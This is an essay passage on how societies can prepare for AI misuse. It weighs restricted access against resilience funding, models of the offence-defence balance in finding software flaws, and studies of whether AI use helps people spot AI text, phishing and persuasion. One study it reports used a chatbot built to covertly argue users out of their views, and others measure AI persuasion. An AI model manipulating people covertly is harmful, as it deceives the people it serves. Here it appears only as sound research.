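Much of the plan aims to help trailing-edge organisations, which run important systems with little money or staff for security. A small hospital may have escaped attack until now mainly because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes attacks cheaper, but security companies still have little reason to design products for a small, fragmented group of poor customers. Translation and distribution would shorten the right-hand side of the inequality for these organisations.

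Ee and Kraprayoon warn against assuming that the natural diffusion of frontier AI will produce an adequate "societal immune response", which contradicts the strongest version of OpenAI's argument from use. Their reasons, which concern budgets, staff and incentives, are plausible, but Ee and Kraprayoon do not compare organisations that received help with organisations left to adopt AI on their own. The evidence for organised preparation therefore has the same gap as the evidence for learning through use.

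They also acknowledge that managed access delays beneficial uses, makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers say about their models, and divides organisations into those with the best AI and those without. Saxe's objection that a few chosen partners cannot do all the necessary work applies more to Project Glasswing than to this plan, which aims to reach many more defenders. But students and hobbyists, on whom Saxe also relies, would probably get low priority in any triage.

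### Who pays for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan want public funding for much of this work. They call for AI-assisted "red-teaming" for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also want bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, to cover more than technology companies' products. These measures help against an attack whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI.

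Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burden people who did not cause it, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule these out, and concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be, especially when investing in resilience could address the same risk.

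Governments have nevertheless neglected resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Legislators must provide money, agencies must coordinate, and somebody must build early warning systems and share the information with local organisations. American government does this badly because it has accumulated so many procedures and opportunities to block action. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president's administration can act alone. It is also morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

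This explanation is convincing, but it also counts against their proposal. If a government cannot manage ordinary policymaking, a crude restriction it imposes may protect people better than a good programme it never funds. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments will need to get better at policymaking for every future technology too. That is a good reason to reform government, but it does not make reform likely within a lag of four to eight months.

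Philanthropy could act faster. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme is based on the principle that no general-purpose technology becomes safe on its own, which Zaremba illustrates with the history of electricity. Early electrical systems caused fires and electrocuted workers and bystanders. They became safe as people added insulated wires and circuit breakers, wrote a national electrical code and set up independent laboratories to test products.

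The foundation's programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Its cybersecurity work will focus on organisations that cannot afford to adopt AI defences quickly enough on their own, which matches Ee and Kraprayoon's priorities. It is less clear how much money this work will receive. The foundation was finalising $130 million in grants, but these are for the whole resilience programme. It also expects to invest more than $1 billion over a year across several programmes, and $25 billion "in the years ahead" on resilience and medical research together. When it made its first grants, it had not said how quickly it would spend the $25 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (2025). Zaremba's essay still gives no annual schedule or separate total for resilience.

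Zaremba and OpenAI agree that society needs specialised institutions, but OpenAI also treats widespread use of AI as a source of resilience. In Zaremba's account, widespread use creates the need for protection, and researchers, standards bodies and public investment provide it. This difference matters most if that investment does not arrive. OpenAI's argument implies that releasing another model would still teach society something useful, while Zaremba's implies that it would mainly leave society more exposed.

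### Slowing the frontier

AI companies can also try to gain time by developing or releasing models more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several such steps in November 2026. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage of training, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after a model advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

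In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation to slow the most dangerous kinds of progress. One proposal would extend the waiting period to perhaps 60 to 90 days and apply it to the whole industry.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, welcomed the steps but expects most of them to have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, partly because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly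 all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they measure the speed of AI development, not the readiness of defenders.

Slowing one frontier company also may not lengthen the lag. If open-weight developers keep working at their usual pace, they will be closer behind when the new model appears. Defenders would then gain only if they had already received a warning and started work. Pausing a release can lengthen the lag more directly, but only until a competitor releases something similar. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

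Amodei's main reasons for the six-week delay were to align the next model better and to protect its weights, not to give hospitals and utilities time to prepare. Protecting the weights better may still help them more than the six weeks do, because anyone who stole the weights could eliminate the lag immediately.

### Whether anyone uses the time

The inequality assumes that work begins as soon as the warning comes. If nobody acts for three months, the bank in the example loses its entire margin, even with the eight-month lag. If restrictions give defenders an extra month and they start a month later because of it, they gain nothing.

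Ee and Kraprayoon illustrate this danger with China's "zero Covid" policy. After the first lockdowns, China suppressed the virus within its borders, and people could travel freely inside the country for about two years. But its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA vaccines, and too few elderly people took them, so a devastating wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. The comparison is imperfect because vaccines protect against a relatively stable threat, while attackers will keep getting better models. An unused delay is therefore more worrying for AI, because the threat would be greater when the delay ended than when it began.

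Preparations for AI attacks were already running late in mid-2026. That June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and industry confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing the response. Such confusion uses up warning time because officials who cannot agree that a capability is dangerous cannot agree on when to start preparing. Meanwhile, the lag between open-weight and frontier models' cyber performance was shrinking, and AISI warned that this would leave defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

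Defenders used some of the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though these then had to be fixed. Most of the programme's launch partners were among the best-equipped organisations in the software industry. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities could benefit from fixes to widely used software, but they still needed staff to install them and to protect older systems that nobody had examined.

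## The case that wide availability helps attackers more

Supporters of restriction worry most about organisations that struggle to install fixes. If a water utility will still be running vulnerable software in five years, giving the same AI model to its staff and its attackers may help only the attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a policy of "nonproliferation" based on this worry and modelled on efforts to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists.

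They want to restrict only some AI. In their view, a technology that can be used for good or ill should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI capabilities for engineering pathogens and attacking critical infrastructure in the second group.

In biology, an attacker only has to make and release one pathogen. Defenders then have to identify it and develop and distribute a treatment while it multiplies, and many viruses still have no cure. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They fear AI could give such a group the knowledge it lacks, and that the next weapon could spread from person to person.

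Infrastructure suffers from what Hendrycks and colleagues call "patch lag". Operators leave flaws in place for years or even decades because the plant cannot stop running, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. Some of the damage would also be slow to repair. Hackers who made digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes could cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient, so their argument applies only to systems that people cannot fix quickly.

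They worry most about open-weight models, and suggest an international agreement not to release the weights of models with an expert virologist's skills. Verified researchers could still use such models through a developer's service. They are wary of licensing AI developers because what counts as a good safeguard changes every year, and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would prefer to presume developers partly liable when someone uses their models to cause great harm.

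Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use", and value it partly because it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Their position is therefore closer to Toner's than her criticism suggests. They and Toner disagree mainly about how much time nonproliferation can provide. Hendrycks and colleagues rely heavily on controlling advanced chips, but that control weakens every year as it becomes cheaper to match a given capability.

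### Rare attackers and extreme harm

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why a society might not get the chance to learn from its mistakes. He imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would want to destroy a city with one, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion people.

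Suppose 1% of those 8,000 people each tried to release a deadly pathogen, and defences stopped 99% of the attempts. Of the 80 attempts, 0.8 would succeed on average. That rate of prevention would be excellent against email fraud, but it might be far too low against a weapon that could kill millions.

The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if the project produced one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if it produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release. An AI model could therefore be dangerous without making mass murder easy for everyone.

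Bostrom leaves open whether any technology would devastate civilisation by default, and does not claim that language models would. The argument also offers only limited support for restricting models, because Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, given that others can rediscover a secret. For the worst cases, Bostrom considers having everyone wear a device that continuously streams video and sound to the authorities. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP, but largely leaves aside objections to such surveillance.

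A more modest proposal in the essay is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection arrives first if possible. This resembles the argument for equipping defenders in advance, but it fails if adequate protection can't be developed.

### Why attackers can start sooner

To use a defensive tool, a hospital has to buy it, check that the supplier will protect patients' records, test that the tool does not interfere with medical equipment, connect it to old systems and train staff. A criminal can start using a model on the day it becomes available. Corsi and colleagues add that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than building a comprehensive defence, which has to work across many systems and keep adapting.

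Kapoor and Narayanan accept this asymmetry in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, although they oppose strong restrictions. They expect AI to change jobs slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance and on resilience, so their general reason for expecting gradual effects gives little reason to worry less about misuse.

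Attackers' advantage is greatest when the attack consists entirely of text or code. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. Some defenders can also act quickly. For example, a browser company can send a fix to millions of people who never have to evaluate an AI tool themselves. Small organisations with old or unusual equipment can't rely on fixes delivered this way.

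### Connected organisations

An organisation that has protected itself may still be at risk from its neighbours. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this problem with airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. This happened to Pan Am flight 103, which blew up over Lockerbie in 1988. The bomb had entered the baggage system in Malta and reached the flight in London by way of Frankfurt.

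In their numerical example, an explosion costs an airline 1,000, and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of an explosion from its own bags. If its partner doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance that a transferred bag will cause one. Screening saves an airline an expected 200 if its partner also screens, but only 180 if the partner doesn't, because one time in ten a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. Screening is therefore worthwhile only if the partner does it too, so neither airline wants to go first. Each then faces an expected loss of 280, though both would be better off paying 185 to screen.

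With identical airlines and costs in this range, the two stable outcomes are that every airline invests or that none does. Kunreuther and Heal apply similar reasoning to computer networks, where an intruder who reaches one machine can often reach the rest. The incentive to protect any one machine can shrink towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Better AI security tools may therefore spread slowly even if they work and everyone can afford them. Insurance, fines, subsidies or regulation could change the incentives. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to organisations that differ from one another and identifies conditions under which investment by some leads the rest to follow.

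Partial adoption can leave a network exposed even if most of its members invest. Suppose that 50 organisations are connected so closely that entry to one gives entry to all, and that each is unprotected with the same independent probability *p*. The chance that at least one opening exists is

1 − (1 − *p*)^50

If each organisation has a 10% chance of being unprotected, the chance that at least one is unprotected is over 99%. At 5% it is about 92%, and at 1% about 39%. To get the network's chance below 10%, each organisation would have to reduce its own to about 0.2%. Most of the benefit to the network therefore comes from protecting the last few members, who are likely to be those with the least money and staff.

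The assumption of independence often fails because organisations buy the same software and use the same suppliers. If the 50 organisations were either all protected or all unprotected, a *p* of 5% would mean only a 5% chance of an opening, but an attacker who found it could enter every organisation directly. Getting into one organisation also doesn't necessarily let an attacker into the others. A hospital can keep its payment system separate from its medical devices, or require a new login between them. If the 50 organisations were completely separate, reducing *p* from 5% to 1% would cut the expected number exposed by four-fifths, so partial adoption would help a lot.

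The calculation also gives only the chance that an opening exists, without estimating whether anyone would find and use it. Unskilled attackers may miss one weak organisation among 50, but AI that searches for weaknesses cheaply would make such misses less common.

### When both sides get better at finding flaws

Wide availability can also help attackers when both sides use AI equally well, at least for a time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a contest to find flaws in a piece of software. The attacker wants zero-days, which in this model are flaws that only the attacker has found. If the software has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, the expected number of zero-days is

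*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

When the attacker and defender each find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. As the defender gets close to finding every flaw, the attacker has fewer left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The second column below applies their formula to software with ten flaws. They assume that a flaw stops being useful to attackers once the defender has found it. The third column changes this assumption to represent an organisation that installs only half the resulting fixes.

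| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws if every fix is installed | Usable flaws if half are installed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

If patches are installed promptly, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws, and the defender eventually wins as tools improve further. If only half the fixes are installed, better tools keep helping the attacker, however good they get. A browser company might therefore benefit from the same advance in AI that makes an old water plant less safe. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' worry about patch lag, but also the case for spending money on installing fixes.

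In the model, defenders also do better when they get access first. If the defender finds eight flaws while the attacker can still find only two, the expected number of zero-days is 0.4, compared with 1.6 when both find two. Withholding the best tools from everyone would keep defenders from reaching the later stage, where more searching helps them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones while they search. If everyone uses similar AI tools, both sides may find more of the same flaws, which helps defenders. New flaws help attackers, because defenders may never get close to finding them all. For these reasons, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous.

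Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect every kind of attack to follow this pattern. It can arise when a defender can block an attack at any given point and has the resources to cover every point. Missile defence probably cannot cover every point, so building more missiles on both sides may keep favouring attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and deception by email for later research, so their result does not show that defenders would eventually catch up in biology.

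### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

Security researchers often publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. In 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, critics cited this practice to argue for releasing AI models too. They said that attackers could build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether this reasoning applies to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argue that publication is more likely to help defenders when attackers would have got the knowledge anyway or could not use it, and when defenders would not have found it themselves. Defenders also need an effective remedy that they can spread easily.

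Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and many programs install patches automatically. Physical locks meet the conditions less well. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Nuclear engineering fits even less well, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

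Many misuses of AI exploit people's habits, which are also hard to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. Detecting artificial voices might require surveillance of private calls and would flag some genuine voices as fake.

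Publication most helps people who have the skill to use knowledge but not to discover it. Releasing a model's weights gives access to people who can run the model but could not afford to train it. An intelligence agency might have managed without the release, but a small criminal group probably would not have. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They consider only security, so publication could still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

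The paper predates AI models that can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. These models make the comparison with computer security more relevant, because defenders can patch the flaws they find. But a researcher who finds one flaw can warn the software's maker before telling anyone else, whereas releasing a flaw-finding model lets everyone find many flaws at once, and no maker knows in advance which ones to fix.

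### Restriction in practice

The US government tried restricting access to advanced models in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system, although a June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

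This episode shows that a government can quickly remove a company's models from the market. It provides little evidence on whether doing so reduces misuse, because 19 days is too short to measure a change in rare attacks, and there was no comparison case in which the models stayed available.

It also shows why opponents of restriction say that capabilities spread anyway. American export controls could stop Anthropic from offering its models, but they did not stop Z.ai from releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Supporters can reply that an incomplete restriction still gives defenders time. Nineteen days is little use to a utility that needs months to install a tool, but keeping expert-level virology models private for a few years could matter a great deal if developers in every leading country cooperated.

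Another objection is that restricting access also locks out defenders. Corsi and colleagues note that limiting access slows the spread of both protective and harmful uses. Hendrycks and colleagues would address this by verifying customers, so that a virologist could keep using a model that anonymous users could not. Withdrawing the model completely would cut off the virologist too. Verification seems easier in biology, where relatively few people need the dangerous capabilities, than in cybersecurity, where Saxe wants to reach thousands of security teams.

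Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly that enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. Restrictions on open-weight models could lead to restrictions on the research that makes them possible. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would accept government approval for every new model or limits on where AI researchers can travel.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this question by proposing a specific limit on virology models and preferring liability to licensing. But they also want chips that report their location and shut down if someone moves them without authorisation. If Toner is right about falling costs, governments would have to monitor more and more of the chips' owners.

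Legislatures can also narrow proposed restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the final version covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. This protected ordinary publishers but left the instructions available to anyone who looked for them.

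## Whether people learn to protect themselves by using AI

If dangerous capabilities remain available despite restrictions, people will face their misuse whether or not they are prepared. Lehane's claim that learning "happens through use" implies that people who talk to chatbots every day are already preparing for that misuse.

People learn best from experience when they find out that they were wrong, but someone who trusts a fake product review may never find out. Regular users see a lot of AI output, which might teach them to recognise it even if nobody corrects their mistakes. But to protect themselves, people also need to resist deceptive messages and one-sided arguments, and notice when their own AI tools are wrong.

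### Recognising AI-written text

Some of the best evidence that using AI teaches people to recognize its writing comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). Nine paid freelancers read non-fiction articles, half written by human journalists and half by AI models working from the same headlines. In the first batch of 60, four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing did little better than guessing. They identified 57% of the AI articles and mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI. Five readers who often used AI for writing identified 93% and mislabeled about 4%. Over five batches, a majority vote of these five misjudged only one article in 300, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were wrong.

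The frequent users knew the words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The other readers took any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI. On average, they rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5, nearly as high as the frequent users' 4.4.

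The comparison does not show that using AI caused the difference. Only one of the five experts came from the original group of readers. The researchers then looked for four more people with similar backgrounds, so years of editing and copywriting may explain part of their skill. The weaker group also included people who used AI for tasks other than writing, and there was no sign in their scores that this kind of use had taught recognition.

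The skill did not always carry over to a new model. One expert who had never used Anthropic's Claude caught 80% of its articles, down from 97% with ChatGPT's, and mistook 30% of the human ones for AI. Three others who were also new to Claude did not have this trouble. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models during the study, four of the five experts coped well, but the fifth went from catching 93% of AI articles to 17%, and then to none when the researchers prompted the model to sound more human. This failure did not show up in the experts' majority vote, but few people can consult four experienced colleagues about each email.

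Wide adoption may help people recognise AI text, but it also makes that skill less useful for spotting fraud, because more honest messages are written with AI. Suppose someone receives 1,000 messages, of which 10 are fraudulent and written by AI. If no honest sender uses AI, a perfect detector of AI text flags only the 10 frauds. If honest senders use AI for half of the other 990, the same detector flags 505 messages, of which only about 2% are fraudulent.

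Suspicion also does harm when people can't tell real from fake. The inexperienced readers in this study doubted roughly half of the genuine articles they saw, and a person who doubts real warnings from their bank as often is no safer than one who believes everything. The study also covers only text, and knowing which words a chatbot tends to use doesn't help someone recognise a cloned voice on the telephone.

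### Phishing training at a health system

Employers have tried hard to teach staff to spot phishing, often by sending them mock attacks. In "embedded" training, an employee who clicks on the link in a mock email sees a page explaining the mistake. This ought to be a good way to learn from experience, because employees make their own mistakes in their real inboxes and get instant feedback.

To test phishing training, UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system, sent 19,789 employees one mock phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page, of a different kind for each group; in the fifth, they saw only an error message. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that the trained groups' failure rate was on average only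 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's.

The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. In a typical mock attack about 10% of recipients failed, but over the eight months 56% of staff clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and fell for the eighth.

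One reason the effect was weak is that employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one but did not finish it. More careful people may be more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished a page of plain advice did no better afterwards.

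The hospital system also required a security course every year. Employees who had taken it in the past month failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. This comparison was not randomised, but it fits earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review. In those studies, people scored better on security quizzes straight after training but lost the gain within one to five months. Ho and colleagues also describe a 15-month trial at another large organisation, in which employees who received embedded training did worse than those who received none. A smaller follow-up found that emails warning of consequences for future failures worked as well as the training.

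The San Diego trial covered one employer and measured clicks rather than stolen passwords. Everyone in it received mock attacks, including the group with no training, so it tested whether adding an explanation helps and could not show whether encountering phishing helps by itself. It also did not record who used AI. Still, if a lesson at the moment of a mistake changes behaviour so little, using a chatbot for unrelated work seems unlikely to change it more.

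Even a real improvement may make little difference to an attacker who needs only one click. Suppose 12% of untrained staff would click a link in a phishing email, and training cuts this by 1.7 points to 10.3%. If an attacker writes to 50 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks falls from 99.8% to 99.6%.

### Resisting an AI that argues

A fraudster or propagandist can now have an AI model hold a conversation with each target. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how persuasive models are in such conversations, using four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

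The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. When the researchers asked again months later, opinions changed by either humans or AI had drifted back substantially, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

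Forty-three of the debaters then studied the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions they could argue with it, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. Even talented people, then, can examine an AI's methods closely without learning to match them. Because these debaters were practising persuasion, the result does not show whether practice helps listeners resist it. Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

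Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether 14 characteristics of the listeners affected the AI's lead over human persuaders. Only two, the listener's initial opinion and prior knowledge of the issue, had a significant effect. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Familiarity with AI was not one of the two. However, the experiments were designed to compare persuaders, not to test whether experienced AI users are harder to persuade.

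Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

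The small covert effect is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, but it does not show that people recognized it, because the subject may have come up too rarely to matter. The third group is more informative about learning, because its members had used a chatbot beforehand and a single conversation still had a large effect on them. But the experiment had no group that had the same conversation without having used a chatbot before, so it cannot show whether earlier use made people more or less resistant. The average effects also combine long-standing AI users with beginners.

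People may even be less guarded when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were debating a person and others an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI could not hold a real opinion or had a fixed position, which would make arguing with it pointless. People may argue back more about immigration or their savings than about exercise. But if the pattern holds for such subjects, labelling AI messages would not be enough to protect readers.

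### Warnings at the right moment

A more specific warning works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans who talked to an AI instructed to change their political views. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60%). Because the conversations moved opinions only modestly even without the notice, the reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale.

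Participants who were also told which side the AI would argue for were no better protected than those who saw only the general notice. The general notice did not significantly reduce trust in AI overall. The researchers asked for opinions immediately after the conversation, so the result does not show whether a warning would still help days later. A criminal would not display such a warning, but an app or messaging service could.

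Warnings can also make people resist the truth. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. Telling people that the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less persuasive, and they pushed back more. Because the conversations were meant to correct misconceptions, this resistance left more people wrong. Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested their notice on such conversations. The notice may protect people from manipulation partly by making them discount everything an AI tells them, sound or not.

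### Skills that fade with use

People who rely on AI also need to notice when it fails or when an attacker has deceived it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI assistance interferes with learning the skills this requires. In the study, 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

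The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone would most need to catch a flaw in an AI's work. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people in it spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

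How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use. Average scores were 65 to 86% in the three patterns where developers asked for explanations, asked only conceptual questions, or made sure they understood the AI's code. Averages were 24 to 39% in the three patterns where developers handed over most of the coding or debugging. Each pattern covers only a handful of people, and they chose how to use the assistant, so keener learners may have asked better questions. The experiment also tested new learning within a single session, so it cannot show whether experienced programmers lose what they already know.

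Colonoscopy offers evidence on whether using AI weakens established skills. Doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and some now have AI that highlights suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, and compared those from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

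If AI caused this fall, a few months of using it made experienced specialists noticeably worse at working without it. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the study's conclusion that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection. Budzyń and colleagues did not randomise the introduction of AI, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the study's adjustments missed.

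A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before they had AI and 39.5% while they used it. After the researchers took the AI away, the figure was 36.3%, which was not a significant improvement on the original 31.9% once they adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' results hardly changed between phases.

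The two studies are difficult to reconcile, partly because they counted different growths. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Switching back and forth may encourage people to rely on the AI's prompts even when it is off. The Norwegian trial was also small, and several of its inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a third set of colonoscopy data, describes the results as reassuring. Together, these studies suggest that people who use AI may lose established skills, but not that they generally do. They offer little evidence that working with an AI makes people better at the task without it, as the Norwegian beginners' clear gain came while the AI was on.

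### Better habits and better systems

Ordinary use therefore seems most likely to teach people to recognize the typical output of the models they use, especially if they work closely with text. That could help an editor or a teacher decide who wrote something. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to pay an invoice, who needs to know who sent it and whether the debt is real.

Other kinds of learning need somebody to organise them. Employers can teach programmers to ask an AI for explanations, and have doctors do some of their work without AI and check the results. Messaging services can show a short warning at the start of a conversation. A follow-up study that Ho and colleagues describe suggests that brief reminders about phishing may help as much as lessons, although the benefit was small. Knowing the subject may also help, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller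 with well-informed listeners.

For phishing, improving systems looks more promising than making people more alert. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, that its filter blocks half of them, and that even a filter that was 99.9% successful could let through some 15,000 malicious messages. The table below assumes that staff would click on 12% of those 15,000 messages. It compares training that cuts the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, as in the trial, with a filter that lets through half as many malicious messages.

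| | Malicious emails delivered | Click rate | Clicks a month |
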